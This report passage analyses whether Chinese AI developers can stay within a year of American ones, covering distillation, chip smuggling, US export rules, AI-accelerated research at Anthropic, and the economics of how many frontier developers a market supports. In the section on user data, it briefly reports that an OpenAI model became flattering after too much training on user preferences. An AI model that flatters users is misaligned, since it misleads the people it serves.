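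A follower also benefits from knowing what works, because it can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader had to run. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Something similar happened with reasoning models after OpenAI released o1. But even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and by then the leader would have moved on. This may be why the gap has so often been several months rather than several years or zero. Chinese developers also still do research of their own, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

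Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, as when Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent. But these moves probably help American companies more than Chinese ones. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

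Training a model to a given level of capability takes fewer calculations as time passes, which helps a follower because it tries to reach each level later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train in 2023 and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many. GPT-4 scores 126 on the capability index, and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.

But costs do not seem to fall fast enough to explain the whole record. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind, and China is much closer than that. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, scored nearly as high and took about one-eleventh as many calculations to train. Six months of falling costs would account for a factor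 of about two, leaving a factor of nearly six to explain. That figure is rough, since Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative and Kimi may do better on tests than on real work. But copied ideas, good engineering and distillation together seem to have helped Moonshot as much as having several times more compute would have.

### How much distillation explains

To distill a stronger model, a developer trains a weaker one on the stronger model's answers to many questions and tasks. Distillation originally meant training the weaker model on the probabilities the stronger one assigns to every possible next word. A closed model's customers generally cannot see all of these probabilities, so the present dispute is mostly about training on the text of its answers. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work.

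Distillation does not require much data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, but the evidence is thin. One of the better examples is Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Distillation helps trailing developers more than leading ones, because a weak model has more to learn from a strong one than the other way around.

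Distillation also has limits. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse at other things, such as recalling facts. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Outsiders also can't distill a model that a company keeps private.

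Moonshot also had little time to learn from the newest American model, Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 52 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale. If a training run takes about three months, Moonshot could have used Fable 5.1 only in the last stages. This is evidence against Kimi being simply a copy of its closest rival, but distillation may still have helped, because Moonshot could have learned more from earlier American models.

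On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models, though distillation is not in itself illegal.

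Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Graylin defends it more fully, saying that most or all developers distill their own models and each other's, including within the United States. He adds that American companies can detect suspicious use of their closed models, but Chinese developers cannot know what people do with open models on users' own machines. He seems right that distillation is common and that outsiders see only one side of it, but it can still help one country far more than the other. His other argument, that China produces too many papers and researchers for its progress to depend on copying, is weaker because talented researchers can also distill.

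The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three sources are anonymous and may favor the side they know best. In a May paper, Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, attributed the closeness of Chinese models to talent and loopholes in export controls as well as distillation.

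scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the timing of Chinese progress. Since some point between August and October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could tuning to well-known tests or the fact that catching up is easier than leading. scaling01 also looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies and did not think much of the estimate. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, attributes Kimi K3 to Moonshot's skill in scaling up known methods, data and training environments.

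This evidence suggests that distillation is one of several reasons for China's progress rather than the main one, though it may well be the largest single factor for some companies. American developers are now making their models harder to distill, which provides a better test. If distillation were the main reason, the gap should grow by several months even if Chinese developers had as many chips as before. The wider difference in scores since October could be an early sign of this, but faster American progress would produce the same result. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. That would still be under the one-year threshold, but one long delay to a major Chinese release could then push the gap past it.

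## Whether an advantage in computing power grows into a permanent lead

American developers have consistently had several times as much compute as Chinese developers, yet Chinese models have stayed a few months behind. An advantage in compute therefore doesn't automatically become a permanent lead. It might if Chinese developers lost access to foreign chips or American ideas, or if AI systems took over the research, so that every extra chip was in effect an extra researcher.

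### The size of the American advantage

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for Forethought. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at 10 to 1 in November 2025. A year later, Dan Wang put it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Segal's figures for the two countries' shares of compute in May 2025 work out to 5 to 1.

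These figures don't form a trend, because analysts count different things. Some count data centers by location. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), for example, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Kahl counted the compute that each country's companies control. Under either method, a cluster that Alibaba rents in Southeast Asia doesn't count as Alibaba's.

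The advantage is also expensive to keep. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy still call the lead fragile, partly because power grids and permits limit how fast companies can build.

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to what any one laboratory has. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. This gap is presumably narrower than the national one because more large developers and cloud customers share the American total. The estimate probably fits Alibaba or ByteDance, which both run large cloud businesses, better than it fits smaller Chinese developers, for which the gap is much larger. Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had a twentieth of the compute, and Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Zhipu combined by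 more than ten to one in 2025.

Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services securing the American advantage also give Chinese models a platform to spread. This helps Moonshot reach customers, but it doesn't help it train its next model.

### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese factories supply only part of the compute that Chinese developers use. Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That decline doesn't mean that Huawei will make fewer chips, since its share would halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed level. The comparison omits China's other chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic wants tighter controls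 and so had a reason to choose a low figure, but MiniMax's trouble finding chips for M4 also suggests that Chinese developers are short of them.

Manufacturing is China's main obstacle. SMIC, the Chinese company trying to replace Taiwan's TSMC as a source of advanced chips, gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does, and they perform worse, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines and relies on an older generation, and Anthropic wants governments to restrict the sale and servicing of those too. Akimitsu finds that China also can't yet make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, and that three companies supply essentially all of it. Ahmed lists the immaturity of Chinese chips as one reason Chinese models may fall further behind.

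A country limited to this output would be much further behind than 9 to 1. Astral Codex Ten reports a projection by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026:

| Assumption | American additions for each unit China adds |
|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 |
| Nvidia allowed to sell China advanced chips | About 2 |

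The first two rows imply that smuggled chips would provide about two-thirds of China's new compute. The third was a real possibility when the post appeared, but Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 chip have so far prevented it.

There are strong signs that chips are being smuggled into China, though the amount is hard to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. Its public evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The figures differ because China lists the country where a server was made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships to. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as a Taiwanese import in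 China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The category includes ordinary servers, which companies may sell freely, but the servers that pass through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much.

Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026, and *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives a similar figure, $10 billion. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers. If each server holds eight chips and each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, the servers draw only 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must therefore rest on earlier years, other routes or the private data that SemiAnalysis sells. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest route runs through the United States, from which traders re-export chips. Jensen Huang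 told Congress in December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted American chips instead of smuggling them, because US law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

### The rules since November 2026

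A new US rule on remote access took effect on November 19. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, describes its purpose as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 of them.
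- Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several data centers that work as one system.
- Data centers that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.
- Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
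- The rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Banks put loans for related projects on hold, and data center operators with Chinese tenants reportedly tried to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, which leaves a large opening. The rule's effect will also depend on how many licenses the Commerce Department grants.

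### Whether controls hold China back or speed up its chip industry

In 2022, China appeared to be reeling from export controls that cut it off from the best chips, memory and manufacturing processes, according to The Information's *Why America's AI Dream Is Failing to Launch*. Chinese developers stockpiled, smuggled and rented American chips in the meantime, and their models are only months behind today. This progress is evidence about leaky controls and a weaker guide to what strict ones would do, though critics take it as proof that the controls failed.

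Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, says they have backfired. The usual argument is that they give Huawei a home market with no American competitor, and that the revenue pays for better chips. Astral Codex Ten replies that China was determined to make its own chips anyway and would use imported ones alongside them. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the controls began. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

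The H200 episode supports this reply, because a government willing to keep out foreign chips can protect Huawei's market without American help. Critics can answer that Beijing might have been less determined to do so if Washington had never shown that it could cut off the supply, though there is no way to test this.

In another version of the argument, scarcity has made Chinese engineers more efficient. Astral Codex Ten denies this and attributes most such claims to mistakes in counting chips. That position is harder to defend now than in November 2025, because Kimi K2.5 has since come close to GPT-5 using about an eleventh as many calculations, though some of that saving probably came from copying.

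Export controls reduce the compute available to Chinese developers now, but they may also give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had. If that industry caught up in 2035, it would be too late to help Moonshot in 2027, but it could still end an American lead that had seemed permanent if China still had a frontier developer.

### What extra compute buys

Developers use compute to run models and to do research. If Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, which Parrack compares to having nine times as many AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. That advantage would matter a great deal in a war, but a country with fewer AI workers can still have a frontier developer.

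More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and, as AI gets better at research, use more AI systems as researchers. It also attracts human researchers. Wang says that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get much more compute there. But doubling compute doesn't double the speed of research, because researchers can't use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time, and a laboratory presumably tries its most promising ideas first. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' AI is equally capable.

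A simple rule gives almost the same number. Suppose research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power a. If a = 0.5 (the square root), a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute works √3.5 ≈ 1.87 times as fast. It would need four times the compute to work twice as fast.

A reasonable first guess is that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute if the number of researchers stays fixed. Economists often model output as depending on two inputs with equal weight. If those inputs are compute and researchers, doubling both doubles the speed of research, and doubling only compute multiplies it by about 1.4. But this is an assumption about how laboratories work, and the true exponent on compute could be well above or below 0.5.

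The exponent would be higher if compute were the only real constraint. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute, rather than labor, limits progress in algorithms, and its model holds only while that is roughly true. A laboratory with plenty of good ideas and too few chips to test them might get nearly the full 3.5-fold benefit. The exponent would be lower if researchers learned little from most extra experiments, or if they had to wait for one long training run to finish before planning the next.

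AI systems that do research will probably raise the exponent. Human researchers are a separate input, and China is strong in them. AI researchers run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so a country with more chips has more of both. This is the best reason to think that an advantage in compute will matter more in the future than it has in the past.

### A simple model of the lag

A faster leader doesn't necessarily keep extending its lead, because the follower can copy. The following model uses made-up values for copying to illustrate what a growing lead would require.

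Let L be the follower's lag, in months of the leader's progress. Let s be the follower's own research speed relative to the leader's, and let k be the share of the lag that copying closes each month. Copying here includes reading papers, hiring people, studying products and distillation. Each month the leader moves ahead by one month of progress, the follower's own research covers s of that, and copying covers kL. The lag therefore changes each month by

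1 − s − kL

When the lag is small, there is little to copy and the lag grows. As it grows, copying closes more of it each month, until the lag settles at

L = (1 − s) / k

If the leader is 1.9 times as fast, s is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The lag then settles at about 6 months with k = 0.08 and about 24 months with k = 0.02. The next table also varies the exponent, for a 3.5-fold advantage in compute.

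| Exponent | Leader's speed relative to follower's | Final lag if k = 0.08 | Final lag if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 8 months | 31 months |
| 1 | 3.5 | 9 months | 36 months |

Over this range, the rate of copying affects the lag more than the exponent does. At the higher rate, China stays within a year of the frontier even if compute is all that counts. The lag at that rate could not exceed 12.5 months if Chinese developers did no research of their own, because copying would by then close a full month of it every month. At the lower rate, China ends up more than a year behind even with the smallest exponent. If compute is all that counts and s = 1/1.9, China stays within a year when k is above about 0.04.

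No independent evidence supports the value 0.08. It gives a lag in the range that people have measured, but so would other combinations of research speed and k. If Chinese developers work 90% as fast as American ones, for example, k = 0.017 also gives about 6 months. Suppose that a crackdown cut copying to a quarter of its present rate. The lag would eventually quadruple in both versions, but after five years it would be about 18 months if Chinese research is slow and copying is fast, and about 10 months if Chinese research is nearly as fast as American research. Measuring today's gap can't show which version is right, because the gap is about 6 months in both.

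Even in the version with slow Chinese research, the lag would grow from 6 months to only about 10 in the first year after the crackdown, and it would take about 21 months to pass 12. In May 2026, Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. By this arithmetic, at least the lower end of that range is possible, but only if governments and companies stopped most copying almost immediately.

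s and k are separate in the model, but they are probably linked. A developer needs compute to use what it copies, and Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distill American models effectively. A chip shortage might therefore reduce both s and k, in which case losing rented data centers could hurt Chinese developers more than the square-root rule implies.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

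The best evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work there by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, including about fifteen interviews and a study of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

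The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

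METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the estimate hard for anyone else to check. In terms of the model above, they are also an attempt to keep k low. Anthropic evidently believes that competitors could use a description of its methods even without the models themselves.

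Anthropic's programming figures support the same conclusion. Its engineers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, though Anthropic thinks the real gain is somewhat lower.

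A rough calculation shows why eight times as much code need not make progress much faster. If programming is half of a researcher's work, the same equal-weights formula gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output per researcher. If progress depends equally on researchers and compute, it speeds up by a factor of √2.8 ≈ 1.7. METR's figures imply a similar speedup of 72% (80% of a 90% increase). None of the inputs is known precisely, so the close match is partly luck, but the two results are at least compatible.

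In May 2026 there were good reasons to doubt that any such acceleration had begun. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and might have just caught up. It might also have made one unusually large increase in training compute, which would have brought progress forward in a way it couldn't keep repeating. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. METR had several more months of data, so an explanation that depends on a single release is weaker now.

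People inside the companies expect more. According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying these companies were close to fully automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had by July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Twice the earlier rate is still far short of the runaway improvement a decisive lead would need, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Choosing which problem to work on is harder to specify and may be harder to automate.

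### Why the same lag can mean more

If AI sped up research only in the United States, the lag would grow. If it multiplied the leader's speed by a further 1.9, s would fall from 0.53 to 0.28 and, assuming k = 0.08, the lag would settle at 9 months instead of 6. But Chinese developers can use AI in their research too. Their own models are only months behind, and Anthropic says they also use American ones. If AI speeds up both sides equally, neither s nor the lag in months changes.

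The difference in ability still grows. When a leader works 1.9 times as fast as before, it makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in 5.7. METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 give a range of 3.9 to 9 months. Chinese developers could therefore stay three months behind while their models became much worse relative to the best available. Judging by their scores since October, this may already be happening. They would still count as frontier developers by the one-year definition, but customers and militaries care about what a model can do and might treat them as if they had dropped out.

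Continuous acceleration leads to a similar result. Suppose the leader's pace doubles every year and the follower gets the same help from AI once its own models reach the same level. If copying still closes 8% of the difference in ability each month, the lag settles at about 5 months, slightly less than before because there is more to copy, though the difference in ability doubles every year. This assumes that a follower can absorb twice as much each year, which may not hold, because a training run takes months however good the ideas are. If copying can't keep up, the lag in months will grow as well.

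The follower's lag will therefore keep growing under recursive self-improvement only if the follower also becomes worse at copying or compute starts to matter much more for research. Both could happen if the leading laboratory keeps its best models private and uses them to do most of its research.

### What could stop the lead from growing

Experiments will probably limit automated research the most. AI systems can produce ideas quickly, but a laboratory has to test them, and the tests compete for chips with the AI systems doing the research and with paying customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a developer that uses 64% of its compute to improve its models and 19% to serve customers. Lin Junyang said in January that serving customers used up most of his compute at Alibaba. If American companies use a larger share of their compute for research,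 their advantage in research compute is greater than their advantage in total compute.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory could use 32% of its compute for research while its American rival used 64%. The American laboratory's 3.5-fold edge in total compute would become a sevenfold edge in research compute, and under the square-root rule its research would move 2.6 times as fast. This advantage lasts only while the American laboratory can afford to use that much of its compute for research. If investors demanded profits and it moved chips from research to serving customers, its research would slow down even if it owned just as many chips.

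Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, which would slow the leader first and give a follower time to narrow the gap. METR's measurements so far, however, show progress accelerating.

Money might overcome both problems, because a richer country can buy more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study by Sytsma for the research organization RAND, models how a temporary lead in human-level AI could turn into lasting economic dominance. Even if the technology spreads fairly freely, the leader's extra income can pay for data centers faster than its rivals can respond. A summary with the same title reports that 40% to 60% of 4,000 simulations ended with a hundredfold income gap that was still growing. These percentages aren't the probability of that outcome, because the simulations cover many combinations of assumptions and nobody knows which are realistic. One country could also displace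 the other with a far smaller gap. The result is useful mainly as a warning that free copying, which limits the lag in the simple model, might not protect a country that can't afford the hardware.

Theft could remove a lead much faster than research builds it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing a model's weights or the methods behind it, and adds that frontier laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign government. In the simple model, if a theft reduced the lag to zero, the leader would need about 9 months to regain half of its old lead with k = 0.08, and almost three years with k = 0.02. Strict limits on copying therefore make a lead larger but also make a successful theft more valuable. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and the country with nine times the compute could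 run far more copies.

China might also pool its compute. If each large Chinese laboratory has 1/3.5 as much as a leading American one, four together would have slightly more than the American laboratory. The government could in principle order them to combine, while competition law makes it hard for American companies to do so voluntarily. Parrack answers that one American laboratory could match a large Chinese effort with a small part of the national total. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute for every Chinese unit, and China puts half of its compute into research. If the United States matched that amount only once, it would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

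Enough compute exists, but no single company has all of it, and assembling it would take a merger, a government program or several more years of construction. Pooling would be awkward in China too, because its developers use several kinds of chips that don't work together easily, some of them in rented data centers abroad, and they would have to take compute away from paying customers. A successful merger would also leave China with one frontier developer instead of several, so the country could lose its place at the frontier if a single project failed.

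## How many frontier developers the market can pay for

A developer that can get enough chips still has to pay for them. In the long run the money must come from customers, a parent company or a government. Economists disagree about how many developers customers alone can support, but the theory and the published accounts suggest a handful rather than one or dozens. The economics don't guarantee that this handful will include both an American and a Chinese company.

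### The case for natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, mainly because of their costs. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has, and answering each additional question costs very little. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train, which is about ten cents per question if spread over a billion questions and a tenth of a cent if spread over 100 billion. The company with the most customers can therefore charge the least and still break even. A second company with an equally good model has to spend the same amount on training, so in principle a single producer would be most efficient, although it could also overcharge. The same model can plan a holiday or find errors in code, so a company that has paid for one can enter many markets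 at little extra cost.

Scarce inputs add to the leaders' advantage. Companies that enter early secure the chips, data and experienced researchers, and latecomers have to pay more for whatever is left. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek thought sums like that would not stop competitors from reaching GPT-4's level for long, but they expected larger models to present a more serious barrier.

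The best-known argument for expecting a monopoly is that conversations with a chatbot give its developer data to improve it, and the better chatbot attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek include this effect but call it relatively minor. Their conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "natural monopoly" suggests, because they expected intense competition just behind the very few companies at the frontier. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but the paper recommends regulating leading developers like utilities, which is unlikely to benefit those companies.

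The market was far from a monopoly the next year. By October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's summary of a later version of the paper. OpenAI had cut the cost of its output by 92%, and some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering their running costs. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) therefore describes fierce competition now and a possible tendency toward concentration later. It also gives more weight to two other forces. Customers get used to one system and find switching a nuisance, and a company with better AI can use it to develop the next model sooner.

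If two companies sell identical models and compete only on price, each undercuts the other until the price just covers the cost of running the model. Customers benefit, but neither company earns back what it spent on training. A third company would stay out, and one of the two might eventually give up. A price war is therefore weak evidence that a market can support many companies, because it may end with only one left.

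### Why cheaper followers may survive

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), written for a *Minnesota Law Review* publication, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib reply that followers can copy the frontier cheaply, that user data no longer matters much, and that a little market power may encourage innovation.

They accept that training the world's best model is very expensive but argue that an equally good one is cheap six months later. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training V3, a better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. One reason is that the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, this trend alone would have cut a $100 million training cost to about $16 million, roughly three times what DeepSeek reported. Over six months, however, the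 trend would save a follower only about 40%.

Goldstein and Salib's other reason, that models improve slowly as compute grows, helps followers more. They say that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes 100 times as much, a model 90% as good as the leader's needs only half the compute, and one 80% as good needs less than a quarter. A developer can therefore save a great deal if its customers will accept a slightly worse model, as many buyers of Chinese open-weight models do.

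Critics object that the $5 million figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. But such a model is now far behind the frontier, and a company that wants to stay within a year of the leader has to keep doing new research or copying other people's.

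Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. By these figures, five-sixths of the cost grows with use, so a large developer has less of an advantage over a small one than the natural monopoly argument assumes. But the $1 billion covers only one training run and leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the next model. Goldstein and Salib concede in a footnote that frontier companies are losing a lot of money, which they attribute mostly to investment in research, development and growth. If that spending is temporary, the companies will become profitable when it stops. If a developer has to keep spending to stay at the frontier, research is a fixed cost like training, and the market seems to have much less room for competing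 developers.

Some argue that user data matters less than it did because the most important gains now come from reinforcement learning. Engineers have to build the practice problems and virtual environments for it, and having hundreds of millions of users is little help. OpenAI even made one model worse by training it too much on what users liked, which made it flatter them. This is a good reply to the argument that feedback from more users leads to better models. But practice environments cost the same however many customers a developer has, so the shift to reinforcement learning also makes economies of scale more important.

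*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a newer way that customers' use of a model could protect a leading developer. A company that builds a product on a model learns that model's strengths and failures and adapts its tests and tools to them. Switching to another model means repeating some of this work. In the paper's theoretical model, if customers learn enough from use, the developer charges less at first so that customers build up experience and stay. The effect weakens when experience with one model carries over to another. The effect could also help Chinese developers, because many of the people who have adapted Alibaba's Qwen models have presumably learned how Qwen behaves.

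Goldstein and Salib's point about innovation comes from the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. Companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from what they discover. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to this balance, since the leaders can charge extra for a few months before followers catch up. But the leaders must earn enough in those months to pay for the next model. Fast copying keeps Moonshot in the market, but it also gives Anthropic less time to earn back its costs.

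They add that models aren't identical. Some people find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and a company might pay for both because one is better at mathematics and the other at code. These differences let developers charge more than their running costs, which they must do to pay for research.

Both sides expect a few companies at the front and many more close behind, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Chinese developers are in the second group, but they still count as frontier developers if they stay within a year of the leader. For this report, it therefore matters less whether one company ends up with the best model than whether companies a few months behind can cover their costs.

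### How many companies break even

A standard economic model dating back to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Cournot relates the number of companies in a market to their costs. Each company chooses how much to supply, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total. Let S be what customers spend on AI models each year and F each company's yearly fixed cost, which covers research and training. Assume the companies are identical and S doesn't change with the price.

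With n companies, each has revenue of S/n. The model implies that each keeps a fraction 1/n of its revenue after running costs, because margins shrink as competitors arrive. That leaves S/n² to pay the fixed cost. New companies enter until they only just break even, which happens when S/n² = F, or

n = √(S/F)

With S = 100 and F = 25, the market supports two developers. Each has revenue of 50 and keeps half of it, which is exactly enough to pay its fixed cost. If a third entered, each would have 11 left to cover a fixed cost of 25, so all three would lose money.

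| Market | S | F | Developers that break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| World market | 100 | 25 | 2 |
| Revenue quadruples | 400 | 25 | 4 |
| Revenue and fixed cost both quadruple | 400 | 100 | 2 |
| Closed national market | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Closed national market, higher fixed cost | 25 | 50 | 0 |

A market four times as large supports only twice as many developers, because extra competition reduces margins. If the cost of staying at the frontier grows as fast as the market, the number of developers doesn't change.

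The last two rows describe a country that keeps foreign models out and has a quarter of the world's spending. At F = 25 it can support one developer, but only if that company has no competitors and spends almost nothing on running its models. At F = 50 even this company would fall short by 25 a year, which a government or parent company would have to cover.

Closing a market can also determine where the developers are. In the open world market, both survivors might be American. If China reserved its quarter of the market for its own developers, the remaining 75 would support only one developer (√3 is about 1.7), and China's 25 would support another. The world would still have two developers, but each country would be sure of one. Customers would pay higher prices, because each developer would have a monopoly at home. At F = 50, however, the same closure would leave one developer outside China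 and none inside.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more developers

The fixed costs in the table don't depend on what the companies do, but AI developers choose how much to spend on a model, and they spend more when they stand to gain more.

The economist John Sutton studied markets like this in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs depend on technology, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Sutton called others endogenous because companies choose them to attract customers, for example by advertising or doing research. When the market grows, better quality or a better-known brand becomes more valuable, so every company spends more on them, and the extra revenue funds this spending instead of supporting more companies.

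Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could have many small producers in industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but in heavily advertised ones, such as frozen food and breakfast cereal, a few companies kept a large share however big the market was. He later applied the same idea to industries where companies compete through research.

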